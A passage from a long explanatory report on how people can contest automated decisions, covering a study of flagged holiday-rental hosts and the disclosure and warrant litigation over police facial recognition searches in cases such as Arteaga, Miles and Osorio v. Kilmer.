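All of the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether they had broken a rule or the city had made a mistake. The list, which included "Street code +3.87", didn't help. One participant asked the city to name what was actually missing and added, "Don't give me these numbers." The numbers explained the model's estimate, much as a saliency map explains a match score, but the participants wanted to know which rule the city thought they had broken and on what evidence.

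In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who assessed explanations of a bank's automated decisions found them hard to understand, incomplete and unsuitable for contesting a decision, whether or not the bank had decided correctly.

The hosts would contest different things depending on the mistake they suspected. Someone with a licence could show it to the city, but someone who had never rented out the home would have to prove that they hadn't. Some participants began to question the system itself only in the second situation.

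What participants asked for also depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly didn't care how the system worked, because they didn't know what they would do with the information. Those who knew more asked about the data so that they could raise concerns about privacy and bias, though many doubted that they could use details of the model. Only people with experience of fairness in AI wanted to challenge how the city had developed the system. Nine of the 21 participants had a background in computer science or engineering, so the general public would probably have even less use for technical detail.

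### Who helps, and who is responsible

The hosts wanted help contesting the warning. Most preferred a human reviewer, who could deal with unclear cases, and many wanted that person to understand AI. Many also asked for an independent third party who had legal and technical knowledge, knew of similar cases, and could ask questions on their behalf. Some suggested that people flagged by the system should join forces, because a group could spot a repeated error that looks like bad luck to one person.

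Lawyers and advisers who help people contest decisions may want technical detail that many affected people don't. For *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors, who help people deal with welfare agencies, to design an interface for contesting accusations of welfare fraud. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also asked for short explanations that took account of how a client might feel on reading them. A deployer could therefore give the affected person a page of reasons and give their lawyer or adviser access to the system.

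People who have already had trouble with automated decisions also ask to be heard as a group. For *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held nine workshops with 33 people from three groups whose posts and accounts social media companies had often wrongly removed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. In their designs, participants asked for these groups to be represented in decisions, and for better communication and more compassion. The paper begins with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its real-name rule. Facebook's software had flagged many Native American names. Users appealed one by one, but the company didn't change the system until the affected community went to the press.

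Many people never appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that in Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 had appealed against a decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of the 245 didn't know how, and others expected no reply. Knowing where to write and having reason to expect a reply would have mattered more to them than a better explanation of the decision.

*Conceptualising Contestability* analyses 65 submissions to the Australian government on its 2019 proposal that people should be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". Many submitters wanted people to be able to challenge the system's design, its training data and the part played by human decision-makers as well. Some wanted to allow class actions, or to let lawyers and other groups contest decisions on a person's behalf. Submitters disagreed about whether the deployer or an outside body should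 review decisions. A deployer can reverse its own decision quickly, but an outside reviewer has less reason to defend it. Most submissions came from universities and companies, so people who will need to appeal are less well represented than people who may run an appeals process.

The hosts agreed that correcting the software's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One thought city employees should contest the system's result themselves before sending any letter. Another suggested that the city first contact the person, explain why the system had flagged them and discuss it, then stop the system from flagging them again if the flag was wrong.

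### Do explanations lead to better appeals?

People expect explanations to help. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants described an explanation as the foundation of an appeal, because it could reveal wrong data, such as an error in a credit record. Experiments have mostly tested something else, which is how fair a process feels:

- Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment with several forms of appeal against the removal of social media content. None of them made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal at all, or gave participants a stronger feeling of control.
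- Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a loan scenario. Explanations and the chance to contest each made the process seem fairer in some respect, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did.
- Yurrita et al. (2025) tested with 223 people whether the type of model, the source of the data and the profile of the decision-maker affected how participants saw the decision-maker. Only the profile affected how capable they thought the decision-maker was.

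The first two results conflict on whether a right to appeal makes a process seem fairer, perhaps because people expect less of a social media company than of a bank. Neither shows whether more wrong decisions get reversed. If an explanation persuaded a wrongly refused applicant to accept the refusal, the process would seem fairer but the decision would still be wrong.

Counting appeals would not settle the question either, because an explanation may show people that they have no reason to appeal, as a participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* pointed out. Suppose that a city sends out 1,000 warnings, 100 of them by mistake. Without an explanation, 50 of the wrongly warned people and 300 of the others object. With one, 80 of the wrongly warned people and 150 of the others object. The number of objections falls from 350 to 230, but the share with good grounds rises from 14% to 35%,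 and the city hears from 30 more people whom it has wronged. A deployer could test this by randomly choosing which letters include an explanation. It would also have to investigate a sample of the people who didn't object, to estimate how many mistakes went unchallenged.

Evidence on success comes mainly from Stewart's collection of legal disputes, where the quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Among people who had obtained evidence of how a system behaved, 94% of those given a detailed explanation won, as did 92% of those given a partial one and 94% of those given none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no such evidence lost. Only 11 or 13 people without evidence had reached an outcome, depending on which of Stewart's tables is used, and people with stronger cases may have been more likely to obtain evidence. Still, these figures give a deployer no reason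 to think that a well-written explanation can replace access to the records.

### What contestability by design demands of a deployer

Some researchers want organisations to plan for challenges before putting a system into use, which is called contestability by design. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes the legal scholar Marco Almada's version, which would let affected people challenge design choices during development. Kars Alfrink and colleagues drew up a longer list of measures from earlier research, including safeguards against harmful results, ways for people to intervene in a decision, explanations, human review on request, and tools that let affected people or outsiders examine the system.

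Alfrink and colleagues also applied their ideas to camera cars, which photograph a city's streets. They designed a fictional contestable version and used it to study what would make such a system hard for a city to introduce. Yurrita and colleagues say work of this kind has taken the standpoint of the officials who run the systems, so they interviewed hosts instead.

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, try to measure contestability. They separate systems that people can inspect directly from opaque ones, which people can contest only from outside through approximate explanations, audits and appeals. Face recognition networks are opaque in this sense. The deployer fills in a questionnaire on eight properties and gets a score between 0 and 1. The properties are:

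- whether the system can explain its results, and how users rate the explanations;
- who is allowed to contest, and how easy it is, judged by things like translations, fee waivers and deadlines for a reply;
- whether the deployer keeps records that an auditor can follow, and whether the auditor is independent;
- whether people who contest have protection from retaliation, and whether the system changes after a challenge.

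The deployer assesses itself, and a single score can hide what matters most to the affected person. If the eight properties counted equally, a system with full marks for explanations, user ratings, records and audits would score 0.5 even if nobody outside the organisation could contest its decisions.

Moreira and colleagues also offer a formula that includes the success rate of the stakeholders who do worst when they contest. This would expose a process that works only for people with lawyers. But a low success rate can mean either that reviewers reject good challenges or that the system makes few mistakes. An outsider would have to check some rejected challenges to find out which.

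Stewart's proposal, counterfactual interrogation, goes further than an explanation from the organisation. The affected person would have 30 days to ask for access and could then run up to 50 altered inputs through the version of the system that made the decision. In his example, an employer's software rejects a 58-year-old applicant with a score of 0.42. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71, above the threshold of 0.60. The employer would then have to justify the difference. It would also have to preserve the old version, keep logs for three years and build a way for applicants to run the tests.

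Organisations often reply that a human made the decision. Stewart answers that if the score influenced the human, the organisation must explain why the score changes so easily, and that if it didn't, it is unclear why the organisation uses the system. Police could say that the search only gave them a name. The dispute would then depend on whether they had other evidence to support the match.

Meta made a much easier change, described in *Adding Context to User Appeals*, by letting people add context when they appeal. Its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had reversed the removal of a comment containing hateful statements about Armenians because most members thought the comment was condemning those statements. For a face match, the equivalent would be to ask the person where they were on the day of the crime and require the reviewer to check the answer.

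### Four forms of a right to contest

An organisation that deploys AI can ignore good design advice unless the law requires it to act. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises four forms that a legal right to contest could take, as distinguished by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban. The right can be a rule, which sets out details in advance, such as how to complain and how soon the organisation must reply, or a standard, which leaves the details to whoever later applies it. Either can cover only the procedure, or also the grounds on which a person is entitled to win. The examples here are invented and concern a bank that locks a customer's account after its software fails to recognise her face.

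| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The bank must tell her how to complain and reply within ten days | It must also unlock the account if she proves her identity with a passport |
| Standard | She may contest the lockout, and the bank designs the process | She may contest an unreasonable lockout, and a regulator or court later decides what is unreasonable |

With a procedural rule, a bank knows what to do and outsiders can easily check whether it complied. But the bank could meet every deadline and still reject every complaint, so customers also need grounds on which they can win. A standard can cover systems that lawmakers didn't foresee. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes close to a procedural standard, since it grants a right to contest some automated decisions without specifying how they must be reviewed. Kaminski has questioned whether a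 company whose interests differ from its users' will design an adequate process for them.

Jalil Richardson's lawyer tried for months to present his timesheets. A procedural right alone might have produced only a prompt refusal. A rule that also set out grounds for contesting a decision could require prosecutors to check, within a few days, documents that place a suspect elsewhere, and to ask for the suspect's release if the check confirms them.

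### From a warning letter to an arrest

The hosts had advantages that people wrongly matched by police often lack. Before any penalty, they received a letter that mentioned the AI system and told them where to object. Kimberlee Williams learned only after her arrest that a search had led to it. The hosts could also check much of the city's data because it described their own homes. A person whom a search picks out can check their own photograph in the reference database, but the probe image shows someone else, and they cannot know whether police have its date or place right.

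The host who never rented out the home is the most similar to a person wrongly matched by police. Some participants became interested in faults in the system because that host would have to prove that no rental took place. People wrongly matched by police may want information about faults more often than the hosts did, although evidence like a timesheet would still help them more.

The investigator in Robert Dillon's case phoned him months before the arrest, which is close to what one host proposed, but didn't believe his denial. A conversation like this can protect an innocent person only if the official has to check the answers and record the results.

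Preventing a second false flag is harder with faces than with homes. A city can record that an address has a licence, but an innocent person who resembles a thief may come up again the next time police search with a picture of that thief. Police would need to add a note to the innocent person's record showing which case that person was ruled out of, and the next analyst would have to see the note before passing on the name.

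The findings apply more directly to blocked accounts, refused access and accusations of cheating, where people usually know which organisation made the decision and can write to it. Even in these cases, the data may be harder to check than the hosts' data. A bank customer can't tell by looking whether a template of her typing rhythm is accurate, as she could with her address.

The known wrongful arrests offer only indirect evidence of what misidentified people want. Most accounts come from lawsuits and news reports, which focus on what supports a legal claim or makes a story. Researchers could interview these people about what they wanted to know when police first contacted them, what they offered as proof, and what the officer did with it.

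## What can a defendant find out about a facial recognition search?

The hosts in the Amsterdam study received a letter that mentioned the system, but police in the United States often arrest people without telling them, their lawyers or even the prosecutor that a face search produced their name. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) covers more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years in which police in 15 states used the software and routinely did not tell the people they arrested.

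### Searches missing from the case file

Some officers described facial recognition searches as something else. Police in Evansville, Indiana, wrote that they had identified a man by his tattooed arms, long hair and earlier booking photographs. Police in Pflugerville, Texas, credited "utilization of investigative databases". In Coral Springs, Florida, each search result carried the message "Please do not document this investigative lead." The department said it would reveal a search if asked about it in a criminal case, but a lawyer with no reason to suspect a search is unlikely to ask.

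Miami's police, who kept detailed records, ran 2,500 facial recognition searches over four years. The investigations ended in at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. About one in 16 of the people arrested learned of the search. Some of the searches had a purpose other than identifying a suspect, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts, but the department didn't say how many.

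The Post's figures aren't a national rate, because only 30 of more than 100 departments gave the reporters arrest records and the reporters couldn't reach every defendant. The figures also cover a small share of all searches. Garvie (2023), writing in a defence lawyers' magazine, reports that by 2016 police were running about 8,000 searches a month on Florida's shared system alone.

Under the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, US prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the accused and matters to guilt or punishment. A later ruling makes them responsible for finding out what the police know. This safeguard failed in Miami, where the state attorney's office said police hadn't told it about the searches in the vast majority of cases. After seeing the Post's findings, the police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure, but the prosecutors wouldn't commit to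 reviewing the 186 earlier arrests. Defence lawyers therefore have good reason to ask about a facial recognition search whenever the case file doesn't explain how police got the suspect's name.

### Thirteen requests about one search

In the New Jersey Appellate Division case *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), Arteaga's lawyer learned of a facial recognition search and asked for much more information about it. On 29 November 2019, a man had robbed a phone and money transfer shop in West New York, New Jersey, hitting an employee with a pistol and taking $8,950.

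Detectives sent a still from the surveillance footage to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. The detectives instead sent all of the footage to the New York police. A detective there chose a still, searched with it and returned Arteaga's photograph as a "possible match". The New Jersey detectives put that photograph into two lineups, each with five fillers. The employee picked him after hesitating for more than two minutes. The shop's manager, who hadn't seen the robbery but thought she had met the robber in the shop, also picked him.

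The defence asked the prosecution for thirteen items, which fall into five groups:

- What police searched (items 6, 7 and 11). These are the original probe image, every edited copy with a list of the edits, and a description of the database, including its size, where its photographs come from and how long they stay there. The description shows who could have come up at all. Arteaga was in New York's database because of two old convictions for other offences. If it held only people with such records, a robber whom New York had never arrested could not have appeared.
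- What came back (items 8, 9 and 10). The defence wanted the matched photograph with its rank or score, the scale of the scores, and the candidate list or its first 20 entries. With these, a lawyer can ask why police ignored somebody who ranked higher. The list can also mislead. In one Ohio case, the Post found, Clearview AI's results included the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon, which sounds like a worthless search. But the company says the first two results showed the attacker, who later pleaded guilty.
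- How reliable the software is (items 1, 4 and 5). These cover its name, maker, version and year, its error rates and how somebody measured them, and its results in NIST's tests.
- Who judged the result (items 12 and 13). The defence asked for the analyst's report and notes, name, training and qualifications. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2025) explains why a reviewer's skill matters, using a calculation from the National Academies. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts only 1% of strangers and looks through a list of 50 people, none of whom is the culprit. The chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The real risk may be higher, because the software fills the list with lookalikes.
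- How the software works inside (items 2 and 3). These are the source code and a list of the facial measurements that the program uses, with the weight it gives each one.

The prosecution handed over items 8 and 10, with ten candidates for each still and a few handwritten notes. Many stills came with two sets of candidates, which suggested that the New York police had used more than one program or database. The trial judge refused to order the other eleven items. She reasoned that they belonged to the New York police, and that the evidence against Arteaga was the witnesses' choices, since the search had only supplied a photograph for the lineups.

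Three appeal judges overruled her in June 2023. If the search had picked the wrong man, they wrote, the witnesses had "no actual perpetrator to choose", so the reliability of the search affected the value of the lineups. The information could also help the defence criticise the investigation or point to another suspect. The judges treated New York's police, who held the records, as part of the prosecution team because the force had run the search at the prosecution's request and had already supplied two of the items.

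The judges found flaws in how police had run the lineups but did not consider them serious enough to keep the lineups from the jury. The ruling gave Arteaga material for questioning the witnesses and detectives at trial, and left the jury to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

### Two searches for Tybear Miles

Trial judges then had to decide whether every defendant was entitled to the same thirteen items. The New Jersey Supreme Court answered that question on 24 June 2026 in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a murder case.

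Ahmad McPherson was shot dead in Jersey City in June 2021. No camera recorded the shooting. Police showed an informant, who hadn't witnessed it, footage of men two blocks away a few minutes earlier. The informant knew one of them as "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram name. An officer ran the account's profile picture through a facial recognition system and reported "a positive match" for Miles. The informant then confirmed from a police photograph that Miles was Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and a former girlfriend later identified him in stills from another camera, recorded about 90 minutes before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

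After Miles's lawyer asked for the same thirteen items that Arteaga had requested, the prosecution produced four pages with the results of two searches, each listing ten possible matches. Miles ranked eighth in one search, which the public defender's office says used software from the company NEC. In the other, which used software from Rank One, the first five results were different photographs of him.

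The first list helps the defence, which can ask why police ignored the higher-ranked matches. The second is evidence that the Instagram picture shows Miles because, as Bhatta and colleagues reasoned, a chance resemblance in one photograph shouldn't also raise the ranking of all the person's other photographs. The public defender's office answers that a person with many photographs in the database is more likely to come up in a search. Which list deserves more weight depends partly on the version of each program, since NEC's algorithms improved greatly between 2014 and 2025. Without item 1, nobody can tell whether the eighth place is a reason to doubt the match or the software.

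The seven justices agreed that courts should not apply the thirteen items as a fixed checklist, because what a defendant needs depends on the case. But they ordered the prosecution to identify the tools it had used and to explain how it had used them, and said that such basic information will in most cases be the minimum for a fair trial. Their opinion refers to some items by number and describes others in words:

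| Outcome for Miles | Items |
|---|---|
| The court names the item as one the prosecution should supply | 1 (name and version), 5 (NIST results), 7 (edited probes), 9 (scale of scores), 12 (analyst's report), 13 (analyst's qualifications) |
| The court describes the item without its number, and not always in full | 4 (error rates, including public documents), 6 (original probe), 11 (information about the database) |
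| The prosecution had already supplied part of it | 8 (matched photograph and score), 10 (candidate list) |
| The court overturned the order to supply it, but Miles may ask again | 2 (source code) |
| The court doesn't discuss it separately | 3 (facial measurements), which he may have to seek in the same way as the source code if it is a trade secret |

The court asked only for "information" about the database, while item 11 lists eight questions, from the number of photographs to the privacy policy. Lawyers in later cases will probably argue over how many of them the prosecution must answer. They could also argue over what it must disclose about error rates, because a police force may have no figures for its own pictures.

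### The test for source code

The justices took their test for trade secrets from *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 ruling in which New Jersey appeal judges let a defendant examine the source code of DNA analysis software. The test has two steps:

1. Whoever wants to keep the information secret must show good cause, for example that it is a company's trade secret.
2. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers whether there is a rational basis for the request, including any support from an expert, how specific the request is, whether a protective order could keep the information from competitors, and anything else particular to the case.

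The trial judge in Miles's case had skipped both steps. Arteaga had supported his request with a declaration from a computer scientist. Miles hadn't produced an expert, and his lawyer told the justices, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case." The order in which Miles gets information may solve part of this problem, because once he has the name, version and test results, an expert can judge whether anything in them justifies looking at the code.

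The code may be the least useful of the thirteen items. The judges in Arteaga's case described software that measures the "peaks and valleys" of a face, and item 3 covers these measurements. But Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed his own brief in Miles's case, wrote that items 2 and 3 would not be "particularly useful", because people can't readily interpret the neural networks in current software. The prosecutor pointed this out to the court. Source code can still contain ordinary bugs, for instance in the step that crops a face. But an expert who wants to know whether the software confuses Miles with somebody else would learn more by running the same version on the same pictures, which Bordt and colleagues advise but none of the thirteen items covers.

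### "Only a lead"

The prosecution wanted to disclose much less than the court ordered. In *Letter in Lieu of Brief*, Signorelli (2026) argues for the Hudson County prosecutor that the search's reliability was not at issue in the trial, because the search was an investigative tool and the jury would never hear of it. Miles already had the police report, the Instagram picture and the lists of candidates. With these, his lawyer could ask the officers why they hadn't investigated the other candidates, and could ask about a bystander's note to police that gave the gunman's last name as Collins.

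Signorelli also points out that Miles's case differs from Arteaga's. Miles's sister and former girlfriend identified him from surveillance stills, not from a photograph that the software had found, and no stranger picked him from a lineup built around a lookalike. The informant had also given police an address and a description of a car, which could have led them to Miles without the facial recognition search. The state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), likewise says the search played only a minimal role.

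The ACLU (2025) argues that a search can find doubles who fool even people familiar with the accused, but a sister is much harder to fool than a shop manager who met the man briefly. The other candidates are also less useful to Miles than they were to Arteaga. Arteaga's candidates looked like the robber on the video, so any of them could have been the robber. Miles's candidates looked like Fat Daddy's profile picture, so they might help to show that Miles isn't Fat Daddy, but they don't suggest who else was on the street that night.

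The public defender's office argues that the defence should get the information, comparing the software to a human informant. If an informant had given police Miles's name, the prosecution would have had to disclose what it knew about the informant's reliability, even if other witnesses had identified Miles afterwards. The office adds that the prosecution should not withhold evidence because it is of little importance, though withholding such evidence may justify only a mild remedy. The justices took a similar view, reasoning that police had chosen to use the search and that Miles was entitled to dispute the claim that they would have found him without it.

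By then the two sides disagreed less than their briefs suggest. New Jersey's attorney general accepted that prosecutors should disclose the picture searched, the matches and the general context. The remaining dispute was mostly about the software's performance and inner workings, and the prosecution won on the inner workings for the time being.

### When another agency has the records

Arteaga never received the eleven items. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* reports that prosecutors told the court they couldn't supply the details, largely because the search was done in another state. According to the Post, the New York police refused to provide them, and the prosecutors then reduced the charges.

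Arteaga had by then spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He said he had been visiting relatives in New York State on the day of the robbery, but the family friend who had seen him there died of COVID-19 before confirming it. He pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery, while maintaining his innocence, so he could go home to his two children. His appeal may have helped him get a lighter charge, and it seems to have helped others. Another prisoner told Arteaga he was going home because of Arteaga's case.

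Public defenders in New Jersey told the Monitor that prosecutors still claimed to have no information about the software and advised defence lawyers to subpoena it themselves. The judges in Arteaga's case had rejected that answer. Some companies also make police sign agreements not to disclose how their products work.

Miles may run into the same obstacle. The system that produced his name belongs to a drug enforcement programme run jointly by federal, state and local agencies in New York and New Jersey. When prosecutors asked the New Jersey State Police about the search, an employee said they had no record of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top court orders disclosures in N.J. cops’ use of facial recognition technology* quotes Dillon Reisman of the ACLU of New Jersey, who said after the ruling that "we still don't even really know" which agency is responsible for the system.

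The justices let the trial judge decide what happens if the prosecution fails to produce the information. The judge could tell the jury about the failure, exclude some evidence or, in a serious case, dismiss the charges. In *United States v. Delisfort*, a US Army case from 2025, the prosecution could identify the defendant only through a face search, and never gave him the list of other candidates. The case was dismissed, though the government may bring the charges again. Signorelli notes that the prosecutors had also disclosed surveillance footage on the eve of trial and were otherwise unprepared, so the missing list may not have been enough on its own.

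A judge who can't penalize the prosecution can do little to make a distant agency cooperate. Excluding evidence that police obtained through a search would give prosecutors a reason to settle the defendant's access to information about it before asking another force to run it.

### Asking after the verdict

Willie Allen Lynch, the defendant in the $50 drug case from Jacksonville, got less information about the search than either Arteaga or Miles. An undercover officer had photographed the seller with a phone, and an analyst searched for the face in Florida's shared system. The search returned Lynch and several other people. The analyst said the software had given Lynch one star, but didn't know how many stars were possible. Item 9 would provide this kind of information.

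Lynch never saw the other candidates' photographs. After a jury convicted him, he argued that the prosecution had broken the *Brady* rule by withholding them. Florida's First District Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Lynch v. State* (2018). To win at that stage, he had to show a reasonable probability that the photographs would have changed the verdict. The court held that he couldn't because he hadn't shown that the other people even resembled him, which he had no way of doing without the photographs.

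The judges also relied on the jurors' comparison of the officer's pictures with Lynch himself. But the jurors would have seen the same resemblance if the software had picked out an innocent lookalike, as a witness at a lineup would.

Part of the difference from New Jersey is timing. Arteaga and Miles asked before trial, and New Jersey's rules require prosecutors to hand over anything relevant to the case. A defendant who learns of a search only after conviction has to show that the information would probably have changed the verdict, which is much harder than showing relevance.

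### When prosecutors want the jury to see the match

If prosecutors do offer a match as evidence, a judge may first have to decide whether the method is reliable enough. In *State v. Archambault*, a 2024 Minnesota case, the experts all agreed that facial recognition can be used reliably, but the judge excluded the match after finding that the particular program didn't consistently produce accurate results. Signorelli, who discusses the ruling in detail, notes that the judge still considered such software valuable for investigations. Rege, who testified as an expert at a hearing in the same county, likewise calls the technology a valuable investigative tool and not "a smoking gun" in *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations*.

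The police in Archambault's case had also failed to keep the original candidate list. The judge didn't decide whether this broke the discovery rules, because the match was no longer evidence. The case went ahead on an identification that didn't come from the search. Excluding the match protected the defendant from an unreliable result, but it didn't recover the names of the other candidates.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the standard that already applies to an expert witness's opinion. The evidence would have to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before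 December 2027.

Rule 707 could stop a federal prosecutor from showing jurors a similarity score without a witness to explain it. But it would not have helped Arteaga or Miles, even if New Jersey had adopted it, because their prosecutors didn't offer the match as evidence. The Post reports that Clearview AI's contracts with several police departments forbid them to use its results as evidence in court. Defendants like Arteaga and Miles need a rule about what prosecutors must disclose.

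### Laws that require disclosure

A few states have passed such rules. Laws in Washington (2020) and Colorado (2022) require agencies to tell defendants in good time before trial that they used facial recognition on them. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the Post documents showing that they had told defendants in every case since the law passed. Once a lawyer knows that a search took place, they can start asking for the thirteen items, but neither law includes a list like Arteaga's.

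Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, requires prosecutors to name the system and the databases searched, and to disclose the results that led police to investigate further. Read narrowly, the law may not cover the candidates police ignored, and a defendant needs information about them to argue that someone else was a better match.

Police can also get around local rules by asking another force to run the search. The Post found that officers in Austin and San Francisco, which had banned police from using facial recognition, had quietly asked neighbouring agencies for help. Austin has since forbidden this. A disclosure law would need to cover searches that police request as well as those they run themselves.

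Notice given "before trial" can also come too late to help. Many defendants plead guilty without a trial, and Angela Lipps and Jalil Richardson each spent months in jail before prosecutors dropped their cases. If police had to disclose the search, the probe image and the candidate list at a defendant's first court appearance, a lawyer could raise the possibility of a false match when the judge decides on bail.

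## What must police tell the judge who signs the warrant?

Disclosure rules help defendants after prosecutors have filed charges. By then, a person arrested on a warrant may have spent weeks in jail. No general federal rule requires American police to tell the judge who signs the warrant that they found the suspect with facial recognition. But police may not mislead the judge, and several people found this way have argued that hiding the search did so.

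### Probable cause and false statements

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and allows a warrant only on probable cause (discussed in Luckett, 2025). For an arrest, probable cause means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. For a search, it means a fair probability of finding evidence in the place police want to search. Courts don't attach a percentage to probable cause, and it can exist even when guilt is less likely than not.

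The officer sets out the grounds in an affidavit, a sworn written statement. The suspect isn't there to object, so the judge usually knows only what the officer has chosen to include. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the US Supreme Court allowed defendants to challenge a warrant afterwards because of false statements in the affidavit. The ACLU's brief in *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio homicide case, describes how courts there apply the test:

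1. The defendant must show that the officer probably made a false statement, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the truth. An officer is reckless if he seriously doubted what he was writing.
2. Leaving something out counts as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about whether the omission would do so.
3. The court removes the false statement and asks whether the rest gives probable cause. If it doesn't, the prosecution can't use what police found with the warrant.

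When an officer leaves facts out of a warrant application, courts generally add them and ask whether there would still have been probable cause. A careless mistake is not enough to defeat a warrant, nor is an omission that would not have affected probable cause.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, then left when the teller refused. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter's account of the case, reports that a detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the bank's camera through facial recognition software. The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Kilmer concluded that the suspect was Osorio, but the lawsuit does not explain why. Osorio's lawyers say that he and the suspect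 had different haircuts, head shapes and features, and shared little beyond being Black men with facial hair.

When Kilmer applied for a warrant, he wrote that he had identified the suspect with "investigatory tools". A judge could not tell from that phrase that software had supplied the suspect's name and one other.

Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where a grand jury indicted him for forgery. He spent more than two weeks in jail before his release on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska. (ID Tech dates the arrest to 2024, which seems to be the year of the crime.)

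Osorio sued Kilmer in January 2026 for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused Kilmer's request to dismiss the case. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he had reached his conclusion. The ruling doesn't settle what happened, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

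Hiding a search from the judge and lacking probable cause are separate faults. By Meredith's reasoning, an officer who tells the judge about an uncorroborated match still lacks probable cause. Strong independent evidence may establish probable cause even if the officer hid the search.

According to Uniting Now, Meredith compared an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The comparison is too harsh on the best software, which nearly always finds the right person when it searches with clear pictures. But Kilmer's software had returned two different men, so at least one result was wrong.

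The ruling is harder to defend when the software is accurate. Police can usually arrest somebody based on one eyewitness's account, and a match from a recent algorithm, using a clear picture and a strict threshold, may be more reliable. If probable cause were only a matter of probability, such a match might be enough. *Plausible Cause*, an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, argues that probable cause depends on explanation, not numbers. Police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must have a chance to examine the explanation. A detective who knows only that software returned a name can't give one. Under this view, judges would sometimes reject a warrant application based on a match that was almost certainly right. They could instead ask for the software's error rate on comparable pictures, though many police forces couldn't supply it.

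### Qualified immunity

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. The outcome often depends on how narrowly a court describes the right. Kilmer argued that Osorio hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law. Few courts had ruled on arrests based only on a face match when Kilmer applied for his warrant, but the right not to be arrested without probable cause is old. Meredith considered the mistake so obvious that he denied immunity at this stage.

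Courts have reached similar results in mistaken arrests that didn't involve AI. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Immunity in College Nerf Gun Prank Case* (2025) covers a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Campus police had arrested students for armed robbery after one of them pointed a toy gun at people from a car. The court held that the officers hadn't yet shown they were entitled to immunity, because the students had plausibly alleged a lack of probable cause. Institute for Justice's *Broward County Officers Not Entitled to Qualified Immunity for Arresting Innocent Woman* (2025) describes a Florida case in which a judge let Jennifer Heath Box sue officers after she spent three days in jail because they overlooked obvious signs that she was the wrong woman.

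Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. Other judges don't have to follow Meredith's ruling.

Florence's police policy allows officers to use matches only as leads. Breaking a policy doesn't in itself violate the Constitution, and under a policy template from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a violation can lead only to "internal discipline and/or criminal charges". But the Florence policy helps Osorio argue that Kilmer had reason to know a match was not enough.

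### State v. Tolbert

After a killing on a Cleveland street in February 2024, police obtained footage from a nearby convenience store of someone who fitted the suspect's description. According to the ACLU of Ohio, they sent it to a fusion center, a state intelligence group that pools information from different agencies, which searched with Clearview AI. The search returned at least eight photographs of several people. In an email, the center called one of them, Qeyeon Tolbert, a "likely match" because of "similar facial features". Each page of the results carried a warning that police must verify the results independently.

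A detective named Legg then applied for a warrant to search the apartment where Tolbert was living on parole. He wrote in his affidavit that police had "received an identification" of the suspect through the fusion center. He did not mention facial recognition, the other faces, or the warning.

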